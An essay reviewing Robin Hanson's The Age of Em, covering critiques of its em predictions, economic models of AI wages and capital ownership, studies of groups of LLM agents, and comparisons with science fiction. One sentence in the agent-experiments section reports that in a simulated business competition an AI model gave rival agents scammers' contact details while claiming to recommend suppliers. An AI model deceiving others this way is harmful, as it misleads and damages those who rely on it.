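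The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in this review were wrong and others disputable. At least one number is clearly wrong. Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South, but in the 1860 census they were about a third of the population of the slave states. This correction doesn't affect Hanson's point about complex jobs, but it weakens his suggestion that slavery was usually a minor part of the societies that had it.

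The personality correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because employers would be choosing individuals, who can differ from the average. If docility and exceptional ability were unrelated, about 80 of the world's eight billion people would be in the top ten-thousandth for both. A modest negative correlation would reduce that number, but Hanson concedes that copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector.

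Caplan therefore has a strong case that employers could find docile workers, but a weaker case that docility would be profitable. His fourth step works best when tasks are uniform enough for a test to show what a copy can do. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey argued that human owners would be too slow to supervise ems. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience almost three years between daily checks by its owner. Em managers could supervise more closely, but the owners would have to give those managers considerable freedom.

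Hanson also argues, on Overcoming Bias, that we could understand somewhat more submissive and hard-working ems by analogy with people today. He notes that historians understand men in the United States, France and Germany between about 1820 and 1850 this way, even though those men worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. This is reasonable for changes within the range of human societies. But Caplan predicts that extreme individuals will be selected, and averages for nineteenth-century workers are weak evidence about such individuals.

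### Five random pages

Caplan estimated that if he was right about selection for docility, at least 90% of Hanson's details were wrong. Caplan (2016) put Hanson at the 20th percentile of social science professors for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts he made. Hanson doubted that docility mattered so much for the rest of the book and challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

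In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew the pages from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology and commented on 23 passages. Hanson set aside four where he thought Caplan had misread the text, quibbled over a word or declined to judge. The table uses Hanson's classification of Caplan's verdicts.

| Page | Subject | Accepted | Rejected | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | Growth and innovation | 2 | 3 | 0 |
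| 216 | Cities | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 241 | Clans and mass labour markets | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 304 | Identity | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 336 | Biological humans | 2 | 1 | 2 |

**Page 189.** Caplan agreed that an em economy would grow faster, but only by a few percentage points a year. He also agreed that copying whole teams would help good firms displace bad ones. Hanson expected less product variety, but Caplan expected more because rich humans would want it. Caplan doubted that urban concentration means anything for ems. Hanson expected most innovation to come from many small improvements, as it has in the past, and Caplan asked why that pattern wouldn't reverse when the innovators are so alike.

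**Page 216.** Caplan asked why computer viruses wouldn't plague ems the way germs plague people. He rejected the prediction of much larger cities, arguing that telecommuting has had little effect on city size so far. He accepted that large cities might allow more social complexity, but called the claim "very vague".

On page 241, Hanson writes that ems can take comfort in knowing that most disturbing events in their lives were part of their clan's plan. Caplan replied that the only thing likely to disturb an em is doing a bad job for its owner, and he saw no reason why such ems would form clans. He could not follow a passage about copied teams sharing parks and neighbourhoods. Hanson sums up the page by saying that em lives would differ from ours in various ways, which Caplan found vague but acceptable.

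On page 304, Caplan rejected predictions about how clan members would see themselves, when copies would regard each other as the same person, and why clans would keep a consistent appearance. He also rejected the idea that ems, who never get physically ill, might pretend to be mentally ill to avoid duties. He did not reject a claim about brand loyalty, again because he considered it vague.

**Page 336.** Caplan agreed that humans could live as retirees if the ems were docile, and that humans without assets or help would probably starve. He again rejected the forecast that humans' share of total wealth would gradually shrink. He also disagreed that humans would merely watch the em economy, and compared them to chief executives who control a firm without following every detail.

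Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias. He had already cited work on provably secure operating systems to support his claim about computer security. On cities, he repeated that fast ems must be close together to meet comfortably in virtual reality, and added that perhaps 20% of ems do physical work. He had no idea why similar innovators would produce fewer small innovations.

The two men also scored the test differently. Caplan said he didn't quite know how to score it but now thought Hanson was "only 80% wrong". Hanson counted 12 rejections among 19 verdicts, or 63%. Three of the seven acceptances were for vague claims, and if those don't count as successes, the figure rises to 79%, close to Caplan's.

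Six of the rejections, all on pages 241 and 304, depend on the assumption that ems are robot-like. Hanson said that without it Caplan would have scored him only 31% wrong, but he gets that figure by counting all six passages as correct. Excluding them leaves 6 rejections among 13 verdicts, or 46%.

With only 19 verdicts from five pages, the error rate for those chapters could easily be anywhere from 40 to 80%. The test also measures how often one critic agreed with Hanson rather than how often Hanson was right. Its most useful result is that Caplan's objections about robot-like ems fell on predictions about clans and identity, which depended heavily on who gets copied. His complaints about innovation, security and cities would apply even if ems had ordinary human personalities.

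### Six assumptions that may fail

In February 2026, Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, extended the regime-change objection to economics as a whole. He argued that economists who write about advanced AI usually change a few numbers in their models but keep the same structure. The table lists six assumptions he questioned and how Hanson treats each one.

| Assumption | How advanced AI could break it | Hanson's scenario |
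|---|---|---|
| Humans do the consuming | AIs that own capital and have goals could spend on their own account | Drops it, since ems spend their own wages |
| Preferences are fairly stable and self-interested | Far more capable AIs could reshape human preferences, as parents shape a child's | Mostly keeps it |
| The law enforces property rights | Enforcement depends on who holds power | Keeps it |
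| Firms have clear boundaries | AI could make both markets and internal management much cheaper | Keeps it, but expects larger firms |
| Agents can be counted | AIs can be copied, split and merged | Partly drops it, by treating clans as units |
| Capital and labour are separate | AIs multiply like machines but act and learn like workers | Drops it in his growth model |

Hanson had addressed about half of this list by 2016, so the criticism applies less to him than to economists who treat AI as another kind of equipment. But his picture of rich, retired humans depends on enforced property rights, and his use of human psychology depends on fairly stable preferences.

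A commenter asked Kulveit for a model whose conclusions fail when these assumptions change. The commenter thought that forecasts of explosive growth, or of a shrinking share of income going to human labour, would hold even if AIs became consumers and human preferences changed. Kulveit pointed to Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He said both rest on unstated central assumptions, and that the chance of those assumptions holding was around one in a thousand for Acemoglu's and one in a hundred for Trammell's.

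The commenter replied that Trammell needed only a short disclaimer that he assumed AI would serve human interests and that today's laws and markets would survive. Kulveit thought this was not enough when the question is who gets the income. He imagined a philanthropist who sets up a foundation run by AIs to advance science. The foundation keeps its patents, reinvests its profits and excludes humans because they would be less reliable guardians. The AIs do what their founder asked, yet no human receives or controls the income, even if the founder later changes his mind.

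The commenter is right about growth and the labour share. In Hanson's model, these results follow from making workers in factories, and it matters little who consumes the output. Kulveit gave no example that overturns them. But he is right that the model cannot show that humans would be rich, since that depends on who owns the machines and whether anyone enforces the owners' claims.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

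Nobody can observe ems yet, but researchers have begun to study groups of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do. These agents are designed AIs, not copies of people, so the experiments test whether patterns in human behaviour extend to such minds.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery et al., 2024) tests whether LLM agents develop shared conventions. In each round, two agents from a group choose a name from a list without seeing each other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent sees only its own recent history, yet the groups settle on a single name. Human groups have done the same in similar experiments.

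The outcome was more predictable with agents than with people. When groups had two names to choose from, they settled on M over Q, X over Y, and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs for each pair. They chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The more frequent winner comes first in the alphabet in all four pairs, and when agents could choose any letter, they favoured A from the start. Human societies can settle on different conventions largely by accident, such as driving on the left or the right, but separate groups of agents that use the same model may keep settling on the same one.

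Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which some AI agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. The agents search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The customers and businesses are invented, so researchers can calculate how good each purchase was. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search step gave them the right options, but did much worse as the number of options grew. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. Because the agents often failed to make the careful comparisons that make competitive markets efficient, a forecaster who assumed competitive equilibrium would have predicted this market badly.

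Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, offers evidence on a much larger scale. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes more than two million registered agents that post, comment and vote in topical groups, with no human users. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compared Moltbook's interaction network with several human networks. The number of interactions rose with network size at about the same rate as in human networks, but on several measures of structure Moltbook was at or beyond the edge of the human range. Agents with many connections mostly interacted with agents that had few, whereas popular people in many human friendship networks tend to know each other.

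The top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. The paper calls this extreme, but the top tenth of households in the Basin of Mexico had a similar share of all house area, so the figure alone does not show that agents behave unlike people. The network's position across several measures is better evidence of a real difference.

Comparing human and agent networks is useful to forecasters because a pattern that appears in both, despite different motives, probably doesn't depend on those motives. Ting (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, therefore goes too far in considering such comparisons not very useful because agents have different motivations and ways of communicating.

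A bigger problem is that people may be responsible for some of the activity. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls the site a social network "any human can control". People also set up the agents and write their instructions, so a pattern on Moltbook may reflect what those people wanted.

### Why human text limits the evidence

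Language models learn from human writing, which very probably includes descriptions of markets, forums and coordination games. When agents form a convention, they may be responding to payoffs that reward agreement, as almost any learner would, or the model may be reproducing what people do in such situations. Only the first explanation would extend to an AI trained without human text. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing the payoffs so that the usual human response loses points.

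We can learn more when AI agents don't behave like people than when they do. The market agents favoured the first offer even though they had learned from many examples of people comparing offers. But developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, so this habit might disappear with different training or instructions. Many experiments also run copies of a single model, so 24 agents are much less varied than 24 people.

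Findings about language models are only weak evidence about ems, because a language model imitates what people write, while an em would reproduce the causes of what people do. Ems could behave like humans where language models don't. If owners edited their ems heavily, the ems could also differ from humans where language models don't.

Even measurements of AI agents may soon be out of date. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition run by Andon Labs, agents often ask their rivals for help. Earlier agents tended to be helpful, but when rivals asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recommend good suppliers, it gave them contact details for scammers. A forecaster who had measured cooperation among the earlier agents would have had to measure it again after one new release.

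## Redoing the analysis for AI systems that are not copies of people

How much of *The Age of Em* applies to designed AI depends on which property of ems each conclusion uses.

| Conclusion about ems | What it depends on | For designed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall to the cost of running a worker | Cheap copying | Holds once AI can do the whole job |
| The economy grows much faster | Cheap workers who can do every job | Holds, but may take longer |
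| Thousands of workers share one training cost | Copying | Already true of language models |
| Most copies live for hours | Copying and human fatigue | Short lives remain, but nobody needs rest |
| Workers marry, pray and take holidays | A human mind | No reason to expect it |
| Clans share liability, and votes depend on speed | Legal persons who own property | Open |
| Selection favours certain inherited values | A stock of human values to select from | Open |

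Retirement falls between these groups. Software gets harder to adapt as it ages, so firms will probably keep replacing old AI systems. But Hanson's ems get a slow, comfortable retirement because they want it and save for it, and a designed AI may do neither.

How the law would treat these AI systems is an open question, because a court can fine a clan of ems, who have savings, but not an AI system that owns nothing. Legislators would have to decide whether the system's developer, owner or user pays for damage it causes. The systems' values are also an open question, because developers shape them in training and could choose values that no human has ever held. Customers would still select among systems to some extent, since a system they dislike would get fewer copies.

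### Wages set by the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out where wages end up if designed AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and if the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy or food. Other work is "supplementary", and his possible examples include hospitality and crafts. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If all work is of this kind and there is only one type of worker, his equation for output becomes

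$$Y = A\,(Q + cH)$$

Here *Q* is the total computing power, *H* is the number of workers, *c* is the computing power needed to replace one of them, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing power. One more worker adds *Ac* to output, so in a competitive market the wage is *Ac*. Labour's share of income is

$$\frac{cH}{Q + cH}$$

Suppose there are 100 workers, and the computing power that could replace one of them produces $50,000 a year.

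| Computing power, in workers' equivalents | Total output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

The wage never changes, while the owners of the computers receive all the growth. Workers can't earn more by doing supplementary work, because if it paid more than *Ac*, computers would take it over.

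Labour's share of income could take decades to collapse. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ or more. At the low figure, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of all computers. For labour's share to fall to 1%, computing capacity would have to grow about 800,000-fold. That would take about three decades at the pace since 2007, which is roughly a thousandfold in sixteen years. It would take less time if AI needed much less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

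Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up higher than before AI. If some workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and producing as they used to, in a competitive economy they would already have moved there.

Hanson is more pessimistic. In his 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he expects human wages to fall to "AI subsistence levels", well below what a human needs to live. He advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs.

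The two economists differ mainly over whether anything besides labour and computing power is scarce. In Restrepo's equation nothing else is, so extra computers never make a worker less useful. In Hanson's 1998 model, each additional worker, human or machine, adds less than the last. For example, if land and other fixed resources earn a fifth of all income and the rest goes to human and machine labour, a thousandfold increase in labour cuts the wage by about three-quarters. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails in such cases, because people in the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise, though this is little help to people who rent their homes. Hanson's assumption seems safer, since data centres and robots need energy, materials and space.

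### Automation against investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examined what happens to wages along the way. They rank tasks by how much computing power each one takes, and machines take over the easiest tasks first. This makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers them. Labour stops being scarcer than capital once the share of automated tasks reaches

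$$\Phi = \frac{K}{K + L}$$

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 91%. In their example with that ratio, wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the threshold.

Investment can postpone the fall. With 100 units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold rises to 99%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If machines can eventually do every task, the fall happens however much anyone invests.

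The paper gives four scenarios:

- If some tasks always remain and automation continues at a steady pace, wages keep rising.
- If machines can do everything within twenty years, the economy grows about ten times faster, but wages collapse.
- If this takes only five years, the same happens sooner.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse and then recover as investment catches up.

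This collapse is consistent with Restrepo's claim that workers as a group gain. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages end up where they would have been with no machines at all, and Restrepo's starting point is also an economy without computing power. Wages today reflect two centuries of investment in machinery, so they could fall a long way without contradicting his result.

For now, more automation may raise average wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of American income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that automation that lowered this share further would increase average wages. That fits the rising part of Korinek and Suh's curve. The same curve later turns down, so extending the trend to full automation would be a mistake.

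Restrepo adds that pay falls slowly if computing power is scarce, because firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other occupations. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, an occupation's pay drops suddenly when a program can do the last of that occupation's tasks.

### Tasks that hold growth back

An em could do any office job that the scanned person could do, but designed AI learns some tasks long before others, and the tasks it cannot do may limit the whole economy. The economist Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive, partly because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

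Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculated the size of this effect. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs, while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Perfect, unlimited software, at about 2% of the economy, would then raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. If *σ* were 0.75, the same change would more than triple output.

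They also simulated economic growth as AI takes over more tasks, including research. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

These results depend on some shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. Halving the resulting rate of automation cut their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They call this use of ChatGPT "heroic" and warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

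Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects to the fixed list of tasks and expects AI to be more general than the model allows. It expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it discusses. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, argues that land, natural resources and slow political change could also be weak links.

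The formula is a good reason to doubt that excellent software alone would transform the economy. It is a poor guide to when AI might do so, because that depends on when machines can do the last few tasks, and past automation offers little evidence about that. Hanson's growth model avoids the problem by treating all labour as interchangeable. This assumption is defensible for office work done by ems, but much less so for AI that writes software well but cannot rewire a house.

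Jones and Restrepo both have ties to Anthropic, which develops AI models. Restrepo sits on its Economic Advisory Council. According to the Chinese translation by 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, Jones took leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic from 30 June 2026, after the company approached him when his article was already in proof.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists expect people to keep working even if AI is better at everything. Their argument comes from David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more productive in every industry.

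Suppose that in an hour an AI system can either do $1,000 worth of research or clean two rooms, while a person can clean one room. Each room the AI cleans costs its owner $500 in lost research, so the owner would do better to keep the AI on research and pay a person up to $500 to clean a room.

Kulveit objects that a worker who can be copied has no ordinary opportunity cost. If a second copy costs $4 an hour to run, the owner can keep the first doing research and have the second clean rooms at a cost of $2 each. No person could then charge more than $2 a room.

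Both calculations can be right at different times. While chips are scarce, the second copy would also be worth more doing research than cleaning, so the rent on its hardware rises towards $1,000 an hour and people can still charge a lot for cleaning. As firms build more chips, the rent falls towards the cost of making and running them, and the price of cleaning falls with it. Restrepo's wage formula covers both situations, because computing power always has some alternative use, though that use may be worth little.

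He also explains why people could not keep an essential kind of work to themselves. If AI did half the essential tasks and people did the rest, the amount of work AI did would keep growing while the amount people did stayed the same. The work reserved for people would become so scarce and expensive that computer owners would start using their computers to do it.

Ricardo's argument shows that people could find useful work at some wage, but not that the wage would pay for food.

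People might keep better-paid jobs where customers insist on a human. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. In slides for a talk with the same title as his article, Jones suggests arts, music and sports. Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large difference in quality, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best medical care because it lacked a human touch. His argument is convincing for medicine but less so for sport, where people want to watch other people compete.

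### Owners of the machines

Hanson's ems earn wages, although low ones. A designed AI cannot legally own anything today, so whoever owns it keeps what it earns.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what this would do to inequality. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate unless something like taxation or war prevents it. They think he was largely wrong about the past, because when people invested in more machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines, so wages rose and the return on capital fell. But if machines can fully replace workers, more investment no longer has this effect, and the people who own and save the most grow richer relative to everyone else.

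To see how quickly this could happen, suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One reinvests nine-tenths of its income and the other reinvests half. After a century, the first family is about 42 times as rich as the second. Today, wages and falling returns would at least narrow the gap. Trammell and Patel propose steep taxes on capital, coordinated internationally because capital can move between countries.

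*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes the same change in terms of "artificial labour", which does the work of human workers but which people can own and accumulate as capital. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point at which income from capital and artificial labour generates enough saving to maintain and extend automation. After that point, owners would no longer need workers' savings to finance new machines.

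All of this assumes that property stays secure, which Hanson's 2026 post gives a reason to doubt. He argues that descendants have always become more capable than their ancestors, adopted different values and won most conflicts with them. He counts AIs as our descendants and expects the same of them by default. In *The Age of Em*, by contrast, retired humans live on their investments because ems respect the same courts. The historical comparison is loose, since children usually inherit their parents' property without fighting for it, but it makes a comfortable human retirement look less secure.

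### Automated firms and concentrated power

In his 2025 essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like*, Patel argues that people focus too much on how clever a single AI might be and too little on what many copies could do together. A firm could copy its best engineer or a whole team, along with everything they know about the business. A chief executive with enough computing power could send copies to supervise every department, then combine what they learned.

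Hanson's ems could do most of this, though they couldn't combine what different copies learned. A developer can already train a new model on the records of many copies' work, so less of what short-lived copies learn would be lost. But copies of one model share its blind spots. If a firm's purchasing agents all tend to accept the first offer, as agents did in Microsoft's simulated market, adding more of them won't correct that tendency.

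In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) considers how such organizations would affect politics. He divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the Covid pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Motors replaced human muscle power, and electric communication made people who process information more useful. The twentieth century therefore produced a large, educated middle class, which may have helped democracy spread.

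AI could reverse this, because a networker's job is to receive information and send out more, and developers can train a model on examples of that. If administration becomes cheap, large organizations can grow larger while fewer people direct them. Myerson fears that this would concentrate power worldwide and undermine political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. He also suggests taxing AI to subsidize education, since people would have less reason to pay for skills that AI supplies cheaply.

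His argument is plausible about jobs and more speculative about democracy. Mass education, war and trade unions also changed over the same period, so it is hard to say how much office work contributed to democracy. But the mechanism does not require AI to have any particular motives. Hanson also expects larger firms, but his firms employ clans with their own money and reputations, who can bargain with the boss. In a firm run on designed AI, a few executives might be the only ones who could refuse an order.

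### How much of a society these works describe

None of these works is meant to describe a whole society. Restrepo's main text is about twenty pages long and covers output, wages and computing power. Korinek and Suh's basic model has a single representative household that owns all the capital, so it cannot show who becomes rich. Jones and Tonetti predict growth rates but not where people will live. Patel describes the inside of a firm, and Myerson describes a change in who holds power. *The Age of Em* covers all these subjects, as well as cities, courts, friendship and swearing.

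The difference is partly due to ambition, but designed AI is also harder to forecast. Hanson could draw on research about human workers, whereas anyone forecasting designed AI first has to specify who trained it and for what purpose. The next version may also behave differently.

The people in such a society would be much easier to describe than the AI systems, because their minds would be the same as ours. Social scientists have studied retirement, unemployment, inherited wealth and countries that live on oil revenue, which all resemble life on income from machines in some way. Restrepo thinks work has given people a sense that others would miss them if they stopped, and he expects them to lose it when their work no longer makes much difference to living standards. Research on these cases could help to show whether he is right. Hanson wrote little about biological humans, but a comparable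 book about designed AI could reasonably be mostly about them.

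## How the result differs from science fiction

Novelists wrote about copied minds well before economists did, and parts of *The Age of Em* could pass for background notes to a novel. Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that the book is like science fiction, except that it has no plot or characters and it all makes sense. Whether it all makes sense depends on how he chose the details.

### How authors choose details

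A novelist has to choose details that keep people reading. Hanson's *Biases Of Fiction* draws on an essay of advice to writers to list some of the effects. Compared with real people, fictional people have more extreme traits, show their feelings more clearly, act from simpler motives and are more likely to fight for what they want. Jacobus, who writes about action films, quotes Hanson's observation that most stories are not about work, and that the few exceptions tend to be about unusual jobs such as soldier, detective and doctor.

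An extrapolator needs to describe typical lives, even if they would make dull fiction. If most ems live like a programmer who spends a subjective century in the same office, a description of em society should be mostly about people like her. Her life also has to fit the rest of the scenario, including what her hardware costs and how far away her colleagues can be. Where something is uncertain, an extrapolator can give a range. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky shows why a novelist can't, using the example of a hero who carries a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%) or a black discus (45%) into an alien spacecraft.

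Hanson illustrates the difference with the television series *Black Mirror*, which he told Rutt uses emulations in about a third of its episodes. In one, a company copies a singer's brain and sells the copies to her fans as companions, while the rest of the world stays much as it is now. Hanson finds the product believable, but an em cheap enough to help a teenager with her hair would also be cheap enough to do almost any job, so hardly any people in the story should still have jobs. The writers had a good reason to ignore this, since viewers care more easily about people in a familiar world.

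Hanson enjoys science fiction mostly for the settings. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that many novels give a third of their length to the setting and the rest to a long chase, and that it can be better to stop reading when the chase begins. People who read drafts of his book often asked him to write fiction instead. He has a long file of plot and character ideas, but says he doesn't have the skill to write fiction.

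### Copied minds in three works

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) and the short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer qntm, start from much the same technology as Hanson's book.

| | *Permutation City* | "Lena" | *The Age of Em* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets copied | Mostly dying billionaires, and some poorer people | A neurology graduate, then many others, some against their will | Up to about a thousand very productive people |
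| Who pays | The copies, from trust funds or savings | Laboratories, and later anyone who wants work done | Employers and lenders, who recover the cost from the copy's work |
| What work copies do | Very little | Experiments, driving, and running machines in warehouses and kitchens | Almost every job, mostly in offices |
| What the author leaves out | An economy run by copied workers | Wages, prices and how everyone else lives | Individual lives and most of the transition |

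Egan's novel came out in the same year as Hanson's first article on uploads. His Copies, as he calls them, run at least 17 times slower than people, because computing is expensive. They buy it on a world exchange, where the price changes with demand. We can write the speed that a Copy can afford from its investments as

$$s = \frac{rW}{c}$$

where *W* is its wealth, *r* is the yearly return, and *c* is the yearly cost of running at human speed. The same arithmetic lets one of Hanson's retirees live on savings of $10. If weather forecasters bid up the price of computing, *c* rises and Copies with fixed incomes slow down. The poorest move around the world to wherever computing is cheapest, and stop running when they can't afford any. Some go to "Slow Clubs", where everyone matches the speed of the slowest person present.

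Egan's economics is consistent. Few employers would want a worker who costs more than a human and thinks 17 times slower, so nobody copies workers on a large scale. Expensive computing also suits the plot, in which a man offers rich Copies a place in a computer that will never slow down or stop. The novel is mainly about whether a simulated person differs from a real one and whether a mind needs a computer at all. Hanson deliberately sets these questions aside.

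"Lena" is written as an encyclopedia article, with no scenes or dialogue. Its title refers to a photograph of a Playboy model that engineers copied for decades to test image-processing software. The article describes the first usable scan of a human brain, taken from the researcher Miguel Acevedo in 2031. He approves the early copies, but American courts later rule that he has no right to control how others use the scan.

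Acevedo's copies are valuable because he was scanned before anyone had reason to be afraid. They wake up cheerful and eager to help, whereas most later scans wake up terrified and have to be subdued before they will work. His copies cooperate best if they are told it is 2033. Under heavy workloads they become mentally ill within a subjective year or two, but operators can always start again from the original file.

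The events of "Lena" would be possible in Hanson's scenario, but they would usually be crimes. According to his book's chapter summaries, most ems fear that someone will steal their minds and torture or enslave them, and these thefts cause great moral outrage. "Lena" and Hanson's book differ mainly on who would control the file containing a person's mind, which depends more on law and politics than on supply and demand. Hanson's description of his own book would nearly fit "Lena", which also has no plot in the usual sense.

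### Krugman's interstellar trade

An economist can also reason rigorously about a setting borrowed from fiction. Paul Krugman wrote "The Theory of Interstellar Trade" in 1978, and a journal published it in 2010. He called it "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject". His traders carry goods at close to the speed of light between Earth and Trantor, a planet from Isaac Asimov's novels. Less time passes on their ships than on the planets, so Krugman asked which clock should determine the interest on goods in transit.

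Suppose Trantor is eight light-years away and a ship travels at 80% of the speed of light. The round trip takes 20 years on Earth but only 12 on board. At 5% interest, a $100 cargo has to bring back $265 if interest is calculated by Earth's clock and $180 if it is calculated by the ship's. Krugman showed that the planets' clock is the right one to use, because the trader could have bought a bond on Earth instead, and it would have earned interest for 20 years even though she aged only 12. He also showed that competition would equalize interest rates on the two planets if they are not moving relative to each other.

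He described his theorems as useless but true. They depend only on the physics of time and on people preferring more money to less, so they hold even though Trantor is invented. The first also applies to ems. A bank that lends to an em running at a thousand times human speed would charge interest for calendar time, however long the loan feels to the borrower.

But Krugman's paper does not say what Trantor exports, who lives there or whether anyone would bother to trade. Hanson tries to answer such questions about ems, which requires many more assumptions.

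### Objections to a sharp division

Reviewers disagreed about what kind of book Hanson had written. *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), on a blog about computational complexity, credits him with taking a scientific rather than science-fiction approach. Musgrave called the book "exotic social science" and wrote that, in Hanson's view, commodity markets in *Star Trek*'s Klingon Empire would work like those in Babylon. Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, considered several labels, including "science fiction without any characters?", and compared the book to an author's first science fiction novel, full of ideas that had built up over years. Caplan wrote at Econlib that it "reads like a diary" and is hard to follow for anyone who doesn't already know how Hanson thinks.

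Farrell, writing in Washington Monthly, made the strongest case against separating this kind of forecasting from science fiction. He granted that novelists often bend their predictions to suit a story, but argued that many also work through the social and economic consequences of a trend fairly systematically, and that both kinds of writing give readers a better sense of which futures are possible. If social science can't make specific predictions, as he believes, the remaining difference is "nugatory". He also thought Hanson's future reflected an economist's habit of putting markets first.

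*Is a Novel a Model?* (Cowen, 2005) argues that novels are more like economic models than people usually think. *Permutation City* supports this view, since a reader can extract a working equation from it.

Hanson replied in *Henry Farrell on Age of Em* that Farrell had confused weather with climate. Nobody can forecast the weather months ahead, but scientists can predict how a lasting change, such as more carbon dioxide, will shift the average. Hanson added that examples of possible futures are useful only if they teach us something about the whole range, and if they do, we can know something about which outcomes are likely. He thought Farrell had read a central estimate with wide uncertainty as a confident prediction.

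This is a good answer to the claim that forecasting is hopeless, but it brings the book closer to fiction. If examples can teach us about the range of futures, a carefully worked-out novel can too. The remaining difference is that novelists favour examples with conflict and unusual people, while Hanson favours subjects where theory is easy to apply. Musgrave noticed, for instance, that the book's longest discussion of war takes up only about two and a half pages.

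Some writers also reject prediction as the test of science fiction. In *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, Liu (2026) describes the genre's task as making modern myths. Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* compares science fiction to trying on different scenarios to see how they feel, and adds that its futures are also metaphors. On this view, omitting wages is not a flaw in "Lena", because a story can be about how people treat workers today without forecasting anything.

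### Forced labour

Fiction writers have paid more attention than Hanson to copies who are forced to work. Farrell's example is Hannu Rajaniemi, whose novels describe a solar system full of emulated people called gogols. Their owners can reshape and break them with the same technology that made them, which produces what Farrell calls "vast and distributed hierarchies of exploitation". Farrell thinks Rajaniemi was fairly free to imagine this society without fitting it to a story, because the plots are mostly heists that have little to do with it. Caplan's argument that employers would copy docile people and enslave them leads to a similar world.

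Farrell could not tell whether Hanson's ems were free. Sometimes Hanson seemed to say that ems could detect slavery and refuse to cooperate, and sometimes that it hardly mattered whether they were slaves. Hanson answered that much of the book does not depend on this, though some parts do. He also pointed out that Farrell was making a general prediction of his own by expecting exploitation instead of markets, and that Rajaniemi had endorsed the book.

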